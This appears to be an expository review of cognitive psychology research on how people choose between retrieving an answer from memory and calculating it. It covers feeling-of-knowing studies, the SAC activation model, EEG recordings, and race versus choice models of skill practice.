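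The two theories are hard to tell apart because making a question more familiar may also bring more to mind. In one of the experiments by Metcalfe and colleagues, repeating the cues led people to give more answers, both right and wrong. Providing related information may also make a question more familiar. In a 1985 study, people felt more confident of recognising a state capital after seeing the names of other cities in that state. Those names could have made the state more familiar or supplied more candidate answers.

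The theories nonetheless differ on how people select a strategy. People can notice that a question is familiar before they look for the answer, but they have to start searching to find out how many fragments they will retrieve.

### Koriat and Levy-Sadot's combined account

Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that both theories are right but apply at different stages. The familiarity of the question matters first. If the question is unfamiliar, people hardly search and their feeling of knowing stays low. If it is familiar, they search, and the amount that comes to mind then raises the feeling further. Another group of Israeli participants, asked to name the state where the College of William and Mary is located, offered no answers and rightly felt that they did not know. They had just as many states to choose from as in the Yale question, but the college's name was too unfamiliar to start anyone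 searching.

To test this, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote questions in sets of four. One set asked who composed the music for the ballets *Swan Lake* and *The Legend of Joseph*, and who choreographed each. Most people find *Swan Lake* far more familiar, and they can name more composers than choreographers. Thirty students helped select the questions. In the 18 final sets, the familiar subjects had an average familiarity rating of 9.0 out of 10, and the unfamiliar ones 2.8. In 40 seconds, people could list about seven members of the larger categories, such as composers, and two of the smaller ones, such as choreographers.

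In the first experiment, 40 other students tried to answer these questions and rated their chance of picking the right answer from four options. The ratings averaged 49 percent for familiar subjects and 33 percent for unfamiliar ones. They also averaged 45 percent for large categories and 38 percent for small ones, although more candidates should, if anything, make the right one harder to pick. As Koriat and Levy-Sadot expected, category size affected the ratings much more when the subject was familiar.

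The students also recalled more correct answers in the conditions where they felt more confident, which could support trace access. But Koriat and Levy-Sadot found the same pattern of confidence when they looked separately at the eight sets for which nobody had recalled a correct answer. When given four options, the students were right on only 28 percent of all questions, against 25 percent for guessing, so there seems to have been little hidden knowledge for the monitor to detect.

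In the second experiment, sixty students decided whether to stake a point on each question. They won a point if they later chose the right answer from two options and lost one if they chose the wrong answer. Half had to decide as soon as they had read the question, and took 2.2 seconds on average, including reading time. The other half had to think for 10 seconds first. Koriat and Levy-Sadot predicted that the quick decisions would depend mainly on familiarity, and that category size would matter only after the delay. The percentages of questions on which students chose to stake a point were as follows.

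| Questions | Immediate decision | Decision after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | 60.3 | 69.5 |
| Unfamiliar subject | 21.9 | 27.9 |
| Large category | 47.6 | 57.0 |
| Small category | 34.6 | 40.4 |

Familiarity had a much larger effect than category size in both groups. But category size still made a difference of 13 points in the immediate decisions, which the theory did not predict. After the delay, category size mattered more for familiar subjects, as in the first experiment, while in the immediate decisions it mattered about equally for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Koriat and Levy-Sadot took this as support for their sequence. The support is weak, because a direct statistical comparison of the two groups found no reliable difference between their patterns.

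Familiarity also made people quicker to say yes, as priming had in Reder's experiments. People took longer to say no when the category was large (2,302 milliseconds) than when it was small (2,108 milliseconds). They may have been running through a few composers before deciding that they didn't know. Koriat and Levy-Sadot acknowledge that the time limit, a tone after four seconds, could have allowed a memory search on some trials. They also suggest that some candidates may become active automatically, before anyone deliberately looks for them.

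### When the choice has already begun the search

If fragments of the answer influence the early judgement, a person who is still deciding whether to search memory has already begun to search it. Selection and execution would then overlap, and the first part of retrieval would help select the strategy, as it does in Siegler and Shrager's program. A judgement based purely on familiarity would avoid this overlap because it would draw only on memory for the question, not for the answer.

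Spehn and Reder objected that, in the combined account, familiarity only lets the more important search for fragments begin. They argued that the early feeling itself determines whether the person goes on to retrieve the answer, and that this feeling is usually unconscious. In their view, people notice a feeling of knowing only when it stays strong while the search keeps failing, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue, so psychologists who concentrate on that state mostly observe judgements made after the choice of strategy. Schunn and colleagues made the same point about Schwartz and Metcalfe's experiments, in which people judged their knowledge only after failing to recall the answer. This criticism does not apply to the immediate decisions that Koriat and Levy-Sadot studied, but their students were betting on a later multiple-choice test rather than choosing between retrieval and another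 way of answering.

Koriat (1998) notes that the stronger people's feeling of knowing an elusive name, the longer they are likely to search for it before giving up. Priming the words of a question could therefore make someone more likely to try retrieval and more persistent at it. A single cause would then affect both the selection of a strategy and its execution, even if selection came first.

Schunn and colleagues themselves raised another possible explanation for Reder's priming results. People who wrongly believe they know an answer may have partly retrieved an answer early on, perhaps one that belongs to a similar question. In that case, they would still be retrieving first, but retrieving the wrong thing. General-knowledge questions can't easily settle this, because nobody can control what a person has learned about *Swan Lake* over a lifetime. Arithmetic gives experimenters more control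 because they can show people an unfamiliar problem many times but rarely give them the chance to work out or study its answer.

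## Retrieve or calculate: a decision made in under a second, 1992 to 2009

Almost everyone has to calculate 23 × 27 at first, but a person who sees the problem twenty times in an hour will begin to remember the answer. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing*, studied this change by repeating two-digit problems and making people choose a strategy each time. Participants had 850 milliseconds after a problem appeared to pick "retrieve" or "calculate". They then had 1.4 seconds to begin their answer if they had picked "retrieve", or 20 seconds if they had picked "calculate". A correct retrieval within the deadline earned much more than a correct calculation. Reder and Ritter kept the first deadline short so that people would choose before they could have recalled the answer.

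The first of the two experiments used addition and multiplication problems. Many participants chose "retrieve" for every addition problem but then calculated the answer very fast, so Reder and Ritter replaced addition in the second experiment with a slower, invented operation called sharp. To work out 52 # 34, a person adds the tens digits (5 + 3 = 8) and the units digits (2 + 4 = 6), multiplies the two totals together, and then multiplies the result by 3 to get 144.

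Participants practised 18 problems over 200 trials. When they chose to retrieve an answer, they usually could, and when they chose to calculate, they usually could not have retrieved it. But Reder and Ritter also included problems with the operator switched. Someone who had practised 23 × 27 might see 23 # 27, which they had never worked out. People chose "retrieve" for these problems as often as for the ones they had practised. How often the two numbers had appeared together predicted the choice better than whether the person knew the answer.

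### Did people glimpse an answer?

The switched problems show that people were not detecting the correct answer, since they had never learned it. They could still have been partly recalling a wrong one, which could also explain Reder's priming results. For instance, someone who mistakes 23 # 27 for 23 × 27 may half-recall 621 and press "retrieve". An experiment in Schwartz and Metcalfe's *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* had given this idea some support, because priming the answer raised the feeling of knowing too. However, Schwartz and Metcalfe saw difficulties with that experiment and ran another to remedy them.

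Schunn and colleagues dealt with the objection by showing people some problems many times but rarely letting them answer. Each participant saw 16 problems, in random order, over 252 trials. Twelve of the problems always required an answer. The other four required an answer on an average of two in every seven showings. On the rest, the screen went blank as soon as the participant chose a strategy, and the next problem followed. Participants could not tell in advance which trials would go blank. These blank trials should make people more likely to choose "retrieve" if they rely on the familiarity of the problem, but not if they rely on a glimpsed answer, because the blank trials give them no answer to remember.

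A correct retrieval on time earned 50 points and a correct calculation 5, with a thousand points worth a dollar. Students calculated with pencil and paper, so nobody could pass off a calculation as retrieval within 1.4 seconds. Twenty-five students took part. A misprint in the 1992 paper led Schunn and colleagues to teach the first six the wrong version of sharp, which made no detectable difference. They excluded one student who did not finish and four who chose "retrieve" on fewer than 30 trials. The averages for the other 20 were as follows.

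| Operation and choice | Share of choices (%) | Time to choose (ms) | Time to a correct answer (ms) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, calculate | 66.2 | 647 | 7,787 | 90.1 |
| Multiplication, retrieve | 33.8 | 607 | 1,415 | 67.6 |
| Sharp, calculate | 61.1 | 645 | 7,235 | 86.7 |
| Sharp, retrieve | 38.9 | 596 | 1,376 | 65.1 |

People therefore chose in under 650 milliseconds on average. This was much faster than the immediate decisions that Koriat and Levy-Sadot studied, so fragments of an answer had less time to come to mind.

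Schunn and colleagues scored "retrieve" as the right choice if a correct answer followed within 1.4 seconds, and "calculate" as right if one did not. They then computed d′, which measures how well people distinguish two kinds of case and is 0 for someone who guesses. A person with no bias toward either choice and a d′ of 2 would choose "retrieve" for 84 percent of the answers they can retrieve and 16 percent of those they can't. The participants averaged 1.95 for multiplication and 2.07 for sharp. These figures may slightly overstate how well they chose, because someone who knew the answer but cautiously chose to calculate, and then worked it out on paper, would count as having chosen correctly.

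Participants knew the answers to only about 10 percent of the rarely answered problems, compared with 26 percent of the others. Yet the more often one of these problems had appeared, the more likely they were to choose "retrieve" for it. The number of times they had answered it had, if anything, the opposite effect. Extra showings also did not speed up their answers, although a speedup would be expected if people were practising retrieval on the blank trials. By the definitions in the opening section, this is evidence of an independent effect, because seeing a problem changed which strategy people selected without changing how fast they executed it.

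Schunn and colleagues made a further comparison, which is weaker evidence against the objection than the effect of the number of showings. They added up the seconds each person had spent choosing a strategy for a problem, answering it and studying the answer. When they matched problems on this total exposure, people chose "retrieve" equally often for the rarely answered problems and the ordinary ones. But a blank trial adds only about 0.65 seconds of exposure and a trial with a calculation adds 8 seconds or more, so it takes at least a dozen blank trials to equal one calculation. Two problems with the same exposure will therefore often have had a similar number of answers, and people who relied on glimpsed answers would also choose "retrieve" about equally often for both.

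### The source-activation model

Schunn and colleagues used a computer model called SAC, for "source of activation confusion", to explain how familiarity could determine the choice. It represents memory as a network with a node for each number, operator, whole problem and answer. The nodes for 23, × and 27 link to the node for 23 × 27, which links to the node for 621. The model creates a problem's node when the problem first appears.

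Every node has a base strength, *B*, which reflects how often and how recently the person has met it:

*B* = *c* Σ *t*ᵢ⁻ᵈ

Here *t*ᵢ is the number of trials since the *i*th showing, and Schunn and colleagues set the constants *c* and *d* at 5 and 0.175. A single showing contributes 5 units after one trial, 3.3 after ten and 2.2 after a hundred, so its contribution fades quickly at first and then more slowly. The contributions of repeated showings add up.

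A node also has a current activation, *A*, which jumps when the person sees or thinks of the item. After each trial it drops back towards the base strength by

*p*(*A* − *B*)

with *p* set at 0.8. Take a node with a base strength of 20 and a current activation of 60. The gap is 40, so the node loses 0.8 × 40 = 32 units and stands at 28 after one trial. It falls to 21.6 after the next trial and 20.3 after the third. The jump therefore matters for a trial or two at most, and the lasting effects of practice are in the base strength.

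When a problem appears, the model gives 50 units of activation to each of its two numbers and to its operator. Each of these nodes shares its activation among all the problems it belongs to, in proportion to the strength of the links. A node with three links of strengths 1, 2 and 3, for instance, sends a sixth, a third and a half of its activation along them. (Links gain strength with use and fade by the same kind of formula as nodes.) The model adds what each problem node receives to that node's base strength and takes the most active one. The probability of choosing "retrieve" is then

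*P* = N[(*A* − *T*) / σ]

where *A* is the activation of that problem node, *T* is the person's threshold, and N gives the area under the normal curve to the left of the value in brackets. At the threshold the probability is exactly one half. The constant σ, set at 45, determines how gradually it rises on either side. Cautious people have high thresholds and optimistic ones have low thresholds, so Schunn and colleagues fitted *T* to each participant, within a range from 30 to 200.

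With these values, switching the operator makes little difference because the operator sends much less activation to the problem than the numbers do. In Schunn and colleagues' experiment, each number belonged to two problems and each operator to eight. If all the links are equally strong, 23 and 27 each send 25 units to the node for 23 × 27, while the multiplication sign sends only 6.25. Suppose the problem has a base strength of 47, roughly what twenty showings ten trials apart would produce. Its total activation is then about 103. If the person sees 23 # 27 instead, the node for 23 × 27 loses only the 6.25 units from the multiplication sign and reaches about 97. For someone with a threshold of 100, the probability of choosing "retrieve" is 53 percent for the practised problem and 47 percent for the switched one. After only two showings, the base strength would be about 6, and the same person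 would choose "retrieve" for the practised problem about 20 percent of the time.

The model also explains why people would judge whether they know an answer instead of just retrieving it. In the network, activation can reach the answer only through the problem node. A person must activate that node to take in the question, and its activation is the feeling of knowing. The judgement therefore requires no extra work and is ready before the answer.

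Selection in SAC comes before the answer, but it uses the first step of retrieval and adds only a threshold. SAC resembles the pupil in the opening section who always looks in memory and counts if the answer that comes up is too weak, except that it makes its check one step earlier, at the problem instead of the answer. Nothing in the model compares strategies or does anything else that would require a separate selector.

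### How well the model fits

Schunn and colleagues first fitted SAC to Reder and Ritter's data. They gave the model the same problems in the same order as each participant, grouped the trials by its predicted probability of retrieval, and compared this with how often participants chose "retrieve". The model accounted for 85 percent of the variation. Much of that came from the personal thresholds. When they randomly shuffled each person's predictions across trials, which kept only that person's overall willingness to retrieve, the predictions still accounted for 54 percent.

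They then applied the model to their own experiment, keeping every setting except those specific to each participant. The model accounted for 69 percent of the variation over all problems and 49 percent for the rarely answered ones, which had fewer trials per person.

Schunn and colleagues argue that rival theories cannot explain why the blank trials had an effect. Siegler and Shipley's program, for example, updates its records only when it uses a strategy, so a problem that disappears before anyone answers it should not change them. This argument is stronger than Schunn and colleagues' numerical comparison, which tested a much simpler rival. In that rival, the chance of choosing "retrieve" rises in a straight line over the session, whatever the problem. The simpler rival accounted for 71 percent of the variation in Reder and Ritter's data. A program with separate records for each problem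 might have done better.

SAC also needed an extra rule for eight of the 58 people whose choices Schunn and colleagues modelled across three experiments. These eight almost never chose "retrieve" for one of the two operations, however familiar the problems became. Schunn and colleagues suggest that they may not have wanted to memorise the answers to a made-up operation. The rule sets their probability of retrieval for that operation to zero. Familiarity is therefore only one influence on selection, even in a task that Reder and Ritter designed to study it.

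### The same numbers a day later

In all this work, people chose whether to retrieve or calculate within about an hour of seeing a problem. Over such a short time, memory of the question might mask any effect of partly remembering the answer, so Schunn and colleagues ran a second experiment over two days. On the first day, 25 people practised 16 problems, each 12, 18 or 27 times. On the second day, they practised 16 new problems, mixed with switched versions of problems from both days.

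As in 1992, people chose "retrieve" as often for switched versions of that day's problems as for the practised problems themselves. Yet they answered only 3 percent of the switched problems correctly, against 36 percent of the practised ones. Having seen the numbers before had a much weaker effect for problems from the day before. People chose "retrieve" somewhat more often if they had seen the numbers more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. It came close to significance after Schunn and colleagues removed seven people who chose "retrieve" almost always or almost never.

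They got a clearer result by testing whether a person's choices for a problem on the first day predicted their choices for its switched version on the second. The correlation was 0.71, and how often people had correctly retrieved the answer on the first day added nothing to the prediction. But some of this correlation may reflect general differences between people, who varied widely in how willing they were to choose "retrieve". Those differences would produce a correlation even if everyone had forgotten the first day's numbers.

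SAC predicts a weak effect. At the pace of the first session, 24 hours is equivalent to about 4,800 trials, after which a single showing contributes 1.1 units of base strength, down from 5. The model's predictions for high-, medium- and low-frequency problems were all within one standard error of what people did. But the effects were so small that a model predicting no effect of frequency might have come almost as close.

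### Recording the brain during the choice

If people choose by familiarity, some sign of it should appear in the brain well before they press a button. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task with electrodes on the participants' scalps. Such recordings can time brain activity to within milliseconds, though they are poor at locating it. The voltage on any one trial is mostly noise, so researchers line up many trials at the moment the problem appeared and average them, which leaves the waves that the problem sets off.

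Participants had the usual 850 milliseconds to choose, then 2 seconds to type a retrieved answer or 25 seconds to calculate one on scrap paper. A correct retrieval again earned ten times as much as a correct calculation. Of the 35 participants, nine never retrieved a correct answer in time, and technical problems ruled out seven more. The remaining 19 chose about as well as Reder and Ritter's participants, with a d′ of 2.17 compared with 2.04.

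The main comparison was between problems that people retrieved correctly and problems they calculated, all of which they had already seen 11 to 20 times. Two waves, the P2 and the P3, were larger when people retrieved. The P2 came between 180 and 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared and was strongest towards the front of the head. The P3 came between 300 and 550 milliseconds and was strongest near the top. Both also grew as problems became more familiar. The early difference surprised Paynter and colleagues, because most earlier recordings had shown no effect of familiarity before 300 milliseconds. They suggest that the P2 reflects a rapid check of how easily the person perceives the problem, and that the P3 corresponds to the activation of the problem node in SAC.

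The timing fits a choice that begins before the answer is available. It is less clear that the waves reflect familiarity with the question. In the main comparison, the people who retrieved also knew the answer, so an early trace of the answer could have caused the difference. Paynter and colleagues also examined trials on which people chose "retrieve" and then failed, using problems those people had seen five to seven times. The waves on these trials did not differ reliably from those on calculation trials. Paynter and colleagues conclude that the waves were a better predictor of whether people could retrieve the answer than people's own choices were.

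That finding fits poorly with a theory in which familiarity makes people choose "retrieve" whether or not they know the answer. If the waves reflect the feeling that leads to the choice, they should also be larger when the choice is mistaken. There were fewer than five such trials per person, so the recordings may have missed the difference. Switched problems would provide a better test, because they feel familiar while the answer is unknown, but the experiment included only 16 per participant, too few to analyse. Even the main comparison had only about seven correct retrievals per person, and Paynter and colleagues chose which waves to measure after looking at the recordings.

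The nine people who never retrieved an answer in time showed little or no growth in either wave as problems became familiar. Schunn and colleagues had attributed this behavior to a decision never to retrieve. Paynter and colleagues propose instead that these people lacked the signal that triggers a retrieval attempt. But a decision to calculate everything could itself explain the lack of growth, since someone who has made that decision has no reason to notice which problems are repeated. With only nine people, a modest effect would also have been easy to miss.

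Paynter and colleagues argue further that the choice must begin unconsciously, because the waves appear sooner than the several hundred milliseconds that the physiologist Benjamin Libet thought a stimulus needs to reach awareness. They acknowledge that Libet's estimate came from barely detectable stimuli and that stronger ones probably reach awareness faster. A wave at 200 milliseconds also cannot show when people finish choosing, and in this task they may still have been deciding for some time afterwards.

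### Does anyone choose like this unprompted?

Siegler and Shrager's program calculates when retrieval fails, but participants in these experiments could not. A participant who chose "retrieve" and then failed had no time left to calculate and lost the points. Even someone who usually searches memory first and calculates only if that fails would therefore have to judge in advance whether the search would succeed. The experiments show that people can make this judgement fairly well in about 600 milliseconds, but they can't show that people do so when a failed search would lose them only a second.

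Schunn and colleagues offered ten times as much for retrieval as for calculation because they expected that participants would otherwise play it safe and always calculate. Four of the 25 participants still hardly ever chose "retrieve". The retrieval rates in these experiments therefore don't show how often people would retrieve without the money.

In the Cardiff doctoral thesis *Strategy Selection in Mental Arithmetic Problem Solving*, Mckenzie-Kerr (2007) confirmed that people can choose accurately between retrieval and calculation within 850 milliseconds, and argued that solving a problem therefore has two separable phases, selection and then solution. The choices depended on particular features of a problem as well as its familiarity. Because people made these choices on demand, the result shows that the two phases can occur separately but leaves open whether they normally do.

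For easy sums there is hardly time for a choice like this. Cragg and colleagues' undergraduates needed only 830 milliseconds to retrieve the answer to an addition. If they had spent 600 of those choosing a strategy, they would have had 230 left to recall the answer and say it. Pressing the button takes up some of the 600 milliseconds, and a choice based on a signal at 200 milliseconds would fit more easily. Still, the judgement saves much less time on 8 + 6 than the seven seconds it saves on 23 × 27. Schunn and colleagues reply that SAC also applies to simple problems, and that people usually retrieve the answer to 2 × 2 because it is so familiar. That may be true, but we would also expect people to retrieve that answer if they always tried retrieval first.

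Asking people whether they choose a strategy also cannot settle whether they do, because they might choose without noticing. Spehn and Reder hold that strategy selection is mostly unconscious, so it counts as metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, only if metacognition does not require awareness.

An experiment that did not ask people to choose a strategy in advance provides better evidence. Adults report counting and other forms of calculation much more often for sums written in words, such as "six + seven", than for the same sums in digits. In *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, Arron Metcalfe (2010) suspected that sums in words look unfamiliar, which discourages people from trying to retrieve the answer. Participants practised some of these sums, such as "three + four" and "six + nine", then solved new combinations of the same words, such as "four + six".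 They reported retrieval more often for the new combinations than for sums made of unpractised words. Familiarity with a problem's parts thus affected strategy selection on ordinary sums, as it had on Reder and Ritter's switched problems, although the evidence here is people's own reports of what they did. The result does not show that people decided to retrieve the answer before they began. Practice with the words may have made the stored sum easier to recall, so that retrieval succeeded more often, or finished before counting did, without anyone having chosen it.

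## What practice changes: the shift from calculation to memory, 1988 to 2011

If people can retrieve the answer to a sum before they have finished counting, they must be counting and searching memory at the same time. Logan based a theory of practice on this idea in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988). Psychologists call it a race model because both processes start together and whichever finishes first gives the answer.

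Logan assumed that paying attention to a problem is enough both to store a record of it and to start retrieving any existing records. Neither process is voluntary. People learn a great deal without intending to, and when they have to name the colour a word is printed in, they cannot help reading the word. Logan also assumed that every encounter with a problem leaves its own record. Someone who has worked out 8 + 6 twenty times has twenty records, which race against each other and against calculation.

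In this example, with invented times, calculation always takes 3 seconds. Each record takes 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds to retrieve, with equal probability.

| Records in memory | Average time to answer (s) | Trials on which calculation wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 50 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 25 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 6 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.4 |

With two records, calculation wins only if both take at least 4 seconds, which happens a quarter of the time. Answers get faster even though neither calculation nor any single record does, because the quickest of eight records is likely to be faster than the quickest of two. Each added record saves less time than the one before. The first saves an average of 0.75 seconds, the second 0.44 and the third 0.27.

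Psychologists have found shrinking gains like these in nearly every skill they have timed, from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that one formula, the power law of practice, describes them all:

*RT* = *a* + *bN*⁻ᶜ

Here *RT* is the response time, *N* is the number of practice trials, *a* is the time that practice cannot remove, *b* is the time that it can, and *c* is the rate of learning. If *a* is 1 second, *b* is 8 seconds and *c* is 0.5, the response time falls from 9 seconds on the first trial to 5 on the fourth, 3 on the sixteenth and 2 on the sixty-fourth.

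A race among records alone, without calculation, can produce exactly this curve. If the probability that one record is still unretrieved after *t* seconds is e^(−(*t*/*b*)²), the probability that all *N* are still unretrieved is this raised to the power *N*, or e^(−*N*(*t*/*b*)²). This is the original formula with *b* divided by √*N*, so four records halve all the times and sixteen quarter them. The standard deviation, which measures how much times vary from trial to trial, shrinks by the same factor as the average. Logan's theory therefore predicts a smooth power curve for both, with the same value of *c*.

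If calculation and memory retrieval race, people start both at once and use whichever answer comes first, so they don't choose a strategy beforehand.

Logan tested the theory with alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge equations such as E + 5 = J. This one is true, because J is five letters after E. People start by counting through the alphabet and come to remember the answers. Over twelve sessions, the curves fitted well when people added small numbers. But Rickard (1997) points out in *Bending the Power Law* that people adding 4 or 5 were slower than the curve predicted in the middle of practice and faster towards the end. Logan suggested that some of them had switched to memory tricks partway through.

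Compton and Logan looked for more direct evidence in 1991 by asking people how they had solved such problems. Participants reported counting on 20 percent of trials, remembering on 56 percent, and doing both at once on 24 percent. Most reports of doing both came midway through the shift to memory, and response times on those trials fell between the times for counting and remembering.

A race would produce this result, but so would counting part of the way and then remembering the answer. In a follow-up, Compton and Logan gave participants eight options, including counting first and then remembering, and trying to remember and then counting. Reports of doing both at once fell to 9 percent, and about half the participants never reported it. Rickard suspects that people could not tell what they had done on the difficult trials and spread their answers over whatever options they were given. Compton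 and Logan themselves doubted that people could make such fine distinctions.

### Retrieval against the first step of calculation

Timothy Rickard's alternative, the component power laws model, is a choice model in which people may begin to consider both strategies at once but carry out only one. Rickard illustrates it with an invented operation called pound arithmetic, which uses the same symbol (#) as Reder and Ritter's sharp but follows a different rule. To solve 4 # 17, a person subtracts the first number from the second (17 − 4 = 13), adds 1 (13 + 1 = 14), and adds the result to the second number (17 + 14 = 31).

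Adults also do each of these steps from memory, recalling, for example, that 17 − 4 is 13. The model assumes that people can complete only one retrieval at a time, so when 4 # 17 appears, recalling the answer, 31, competes with recalling 13, the result of the first step. It does not compete with the other two steps.

The model is a network with units for the two goals, "retrieve" and "subtract", and for the two ways of reading the problem, as 4 # 17 or as 17 − 4. All the units become more active together, and the goals and readings strengthen each other. Once one goal reaches a set level of activation, it shuts off the other, and the same happens between the two readings. At first, subtraction wins easily because the person has been subtracting for years, while the link between 4 # 17 and 31 is new. But every trial strengthens that link, whether the person calculates or retrieves, and eventually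 retrieval wins. In one of Rickard's simulations of a single problem, the model calculated for the first 39 trials and retrieved from then on.

Sometimes the "retrieve" goal wins but the problem is still read as 17 − 4, and the network then switches to the subtraction goal. Rickard compares this to an experience some participants described, of setting out to remember an answer and finding that they had to calculate it.

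The power law now applies to each strategy separately. Rickard sets the strength of a link after *N* trials at

*s* = 1 − *k*^(*N*ᶜ)

where *k* is just below 1. With each cycle of the network, an answer's activation closes a fraction *s* of the remaining gap to its maximum of 1, so after *i* cycles it is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁱ. Setting this equal to the level needed for a response, *A*, gives

*i* = [log(1 − *A*) / log *k*] × *N*⁻ᶜ

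which is a power function of practice. If *k* is 0.98, *c* is 0.5 and *A* is 0.8, retrieval takes about 80 cycles after one trial, 40 after four and 20 after sixteen. Since calculation is a series of retrievals, it speeds up in much the same way.

The times for all trials together do not follow a power curve, because they mix two strategies in changing proportions. If every calculation took exactly 6 seconds and every retrieval exactly 1.5, the average would fall as people switched from calculation to retrieval. The standard deviation would start at zero, rise to 2.25 seconds when people retrieved on half the trials, and return to zero once they always retrieved. A race in which the average and the standard deviation shrink together does not produce this rise and fall.

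### The 1997 experiments

In Rickard's first experiment, 18 students each practised 12 pound problems up to 90 times per problem over five sessions. On a third of the trials, they reported afterwards whether they had calculated or retrieved the answer. By about the sixtieth repetition they were retrieving almost every time. On 90 of the 216 problems (12 for each student), the reports changed from calculation to retrieval and never changed back. On most of the others, the students went back and forth only briefly.

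Over all trials, the times deviated from the power curve in the way Rickard predicted, and most of the deviations disappeared when he separated calculation from retrieval. Both models explained 94 percent of the variation, but Rickard's used nine adjustable values and the other used five. For 16 of the 18 students, the average times also shrank faster than the standard deviations, whereas Logan's theory predicts that both shrink at the same rate.

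A nineteenth student reported calculating almost every answer through all five sessions. His times followed a power curve with no bend. He started as one of the fastest students and finished as the slowest. A single case proves little, but this one fits the idea that the other students' curves bent because they changed strategy.

The student who kept calculating also got faster at it, which Logan's original model does not allow. The other students sped up too, from about 13 seconds per calculated answer at the beginning to about 3.6 seconds just before they stopped calculating. When Rickard gave them new problems at the end, they took about 8 seconds. So some of the improvement was general skill at the procedure, which neither model predicts, and some was specific to the practised problems, which only Rickard's model predicts.

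By the end of practice the students retrieved almost every answer, but they went straight back to calculating on new problems. They usually calculated even when Rickard reversed a familiar problem and asked for the missing number in 4 # __ = 31, so practice had not simply given them a general habit of relying on memory. But when familiar problems were mixed with new and reversed ones, the students calculated on about 10 percent of trials with familiar problems, up from under 1 percent, and retrieval slowed from about 1.2 seconds to 2. Neither model explains why the surrounding problems matter. People who must calculate most of the time may become more cautious about trusting memory.

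Rickard's second experiment tested the idea that only the first step of the calculation competes with retrieval. Twenty-one students practised alphabet arithmetic, adding 3, 5 or 7. Counting seven letters takes much longer than counting three, but the first step is about equally easy in both cases. The students reported retrieval on 79.4 percent of trials when adding 3, 79.1 percent when adding 5 and 79.9 percent when adding 7.

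Most other accounts instead predict an earlier shift to memory for longer calculations. If calculation and memory race, memory starts winning after less practice when the calculation is slow. With the invented records above, a calculation that takes 3 seconds beats a single record on 50 percent of trials, but one that takes 7 seconds does so on 25 percent. Siegler and Shipley's program, which records how long each strategy takes, should also shift away from counting sooner when there are seven letters to count than when there are three. Rickard accepts that Siegler's data on children support a role for overall difficulty, and suggests that the first step and the whole calculation may both matter, in different settings.

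Rickard's model also assumes that people cannot complete two retrievals at once, and some independent evidence supported this. In experiments by Carrier and Pashler, people could not retrieve a word from memory while deciding whether a tone was high or low. Defenders of the race model could reply that the participants had not practised the memory task until it became automatic, and at the time nobody had run the experiment with practised retrieval.

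### From average curves to single problems

The shape of an average curve is weak evidence for either model. If the answer times for ten problems each drop suddenly from 6 seconds to 1.5, but at different points in practice, their average declines in small steps that look almost smooth. According to Anglim (2011), Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort found in 2000 that the power law itself was largely a product of averaging, and that an exponential curve tended to fit individual learners better. In an exponential curve, each trial removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save, while in a power curve that fraction shrinks.

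In 2004, Rickard therefore examined practice on individual problems. Touron's *Are item-level strategy shifts abrupt and collective?* (2006) reports that response times for each problem dropped suddenly, and that Rickard's model fitted them better than the smooth curves of the race models did. The drops came at different points for different problems, so people did not change their approach to the whole set at once. But the analysis did not directly test whether people sometimes went back to calculating after a drop.

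A sudden drop suggests that one strategy has replaced another, but researchers needed to observe the calculation in progress to learn what happens within a trial.

### Tapping along with each count

In 2009, Bajic and Rickard found a way to tell whether a participant was calculating an answer or remembering it. The participant saw a two-digit number such as 21 and counted silently upwards, pressing the space bar with each count, until the computer said to stop. The participant then said the last number aloud. From 21 there were always eleven counts, so the answer was always 32, and after some practice the participant could simply remember it. Anyone who said "32" before completing the counts must have remembered it. According to *The temporal dynamics of strategy execution in cognitive skill learning*, a dissertation on this method, it was the first to objectively identify the strategy on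 every trial and also time each step of the calculation.

If retrieval and counting race, people should start tapping at their usual speed and stop when the answer comes to mind. Bajic and Rickard used each person's speed at the start of practice to calculate how many taps to expect. For example, someone who originally needed 1,200 milliseconds for four taps and 1,400 for five should have made four taps before a retrieval that took 1,300. On the first five retrieval trials for each problem, when retrieval was slowest, a race predicts at least one tap on about 86 percent of trials, but people tapped on only about 10 percent.

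On the trials just before their first successful retrieval, people still counted all the way, but they paused before the first tap. The pause grew as that retrieval approached, and exceeded 800 milliseconds on the trial immediately before it. The later taps did not slow down, although they should have if retrieval and counting had been sharing a limited supply of attention throughout the trial.

Bajic and Rickard concluded that people had stopped to try to remember the answer, failed or did not trust what they found, and then counted. Wrong answers from memory also became more frequent in the trials leading up to the first success, which supports this conclusion. The sequence is much like that of Siegler and Shrager's 1984 program, which searches memory and counts if the search fails. On this reading, people use one strategy at a time but still carry out part of retrieval before settling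 on calculation.

People could also have spent part of the pause deciding whether to search at all. Reder and Ritter's participants took around 600 milliseconds to choose a strategy, and people might well hesitate longest when an answer is almost familiar enough. The taps show only when counting began, not what people did before that.

### When the procedure needs no memory

Rickard's model explains why people could not count and retrieve an answer at the same time, since counting itself requires recalling the next number at every step. The model leaves open what happens when the slower strategy uses no memory. Bajic and Rickard tested this in a follow-up published in 2011 by removing the counting. Participants tapped until the computer displayed the answer. The number of taps was no longer related to the answer, so they had no reason to count. The instructions even encouraged them to tap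 and remember at the same time, falsely claiming that many others had done well this way.

The results fitted neither a race nor a simple choice. The pause before the first tap still grew as people came close to remembering an answer, by 340 milliseconds over the last five trials before the first correct retrieval. In a race, tapping should have started at the normal time. But people also answered from memory partway through the tapping much more often than they had during counting. On those trials, the first tap came about 745 milliseconds late, while the next three were each only 55 to 68 milliseconds slower than at the start of practice, perhaps because of tiredness. A second experiment, in which people clicked alternately on targets at the left and right of the screen, gave the same pattern.

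Bajic and Rickard suggest that people cannot start two strategies at the same moment, but can run them together once both are under way, provided that only one needs memory. A few participants hardly paused. They may have found it more efficient to start tapping and then try to remember.

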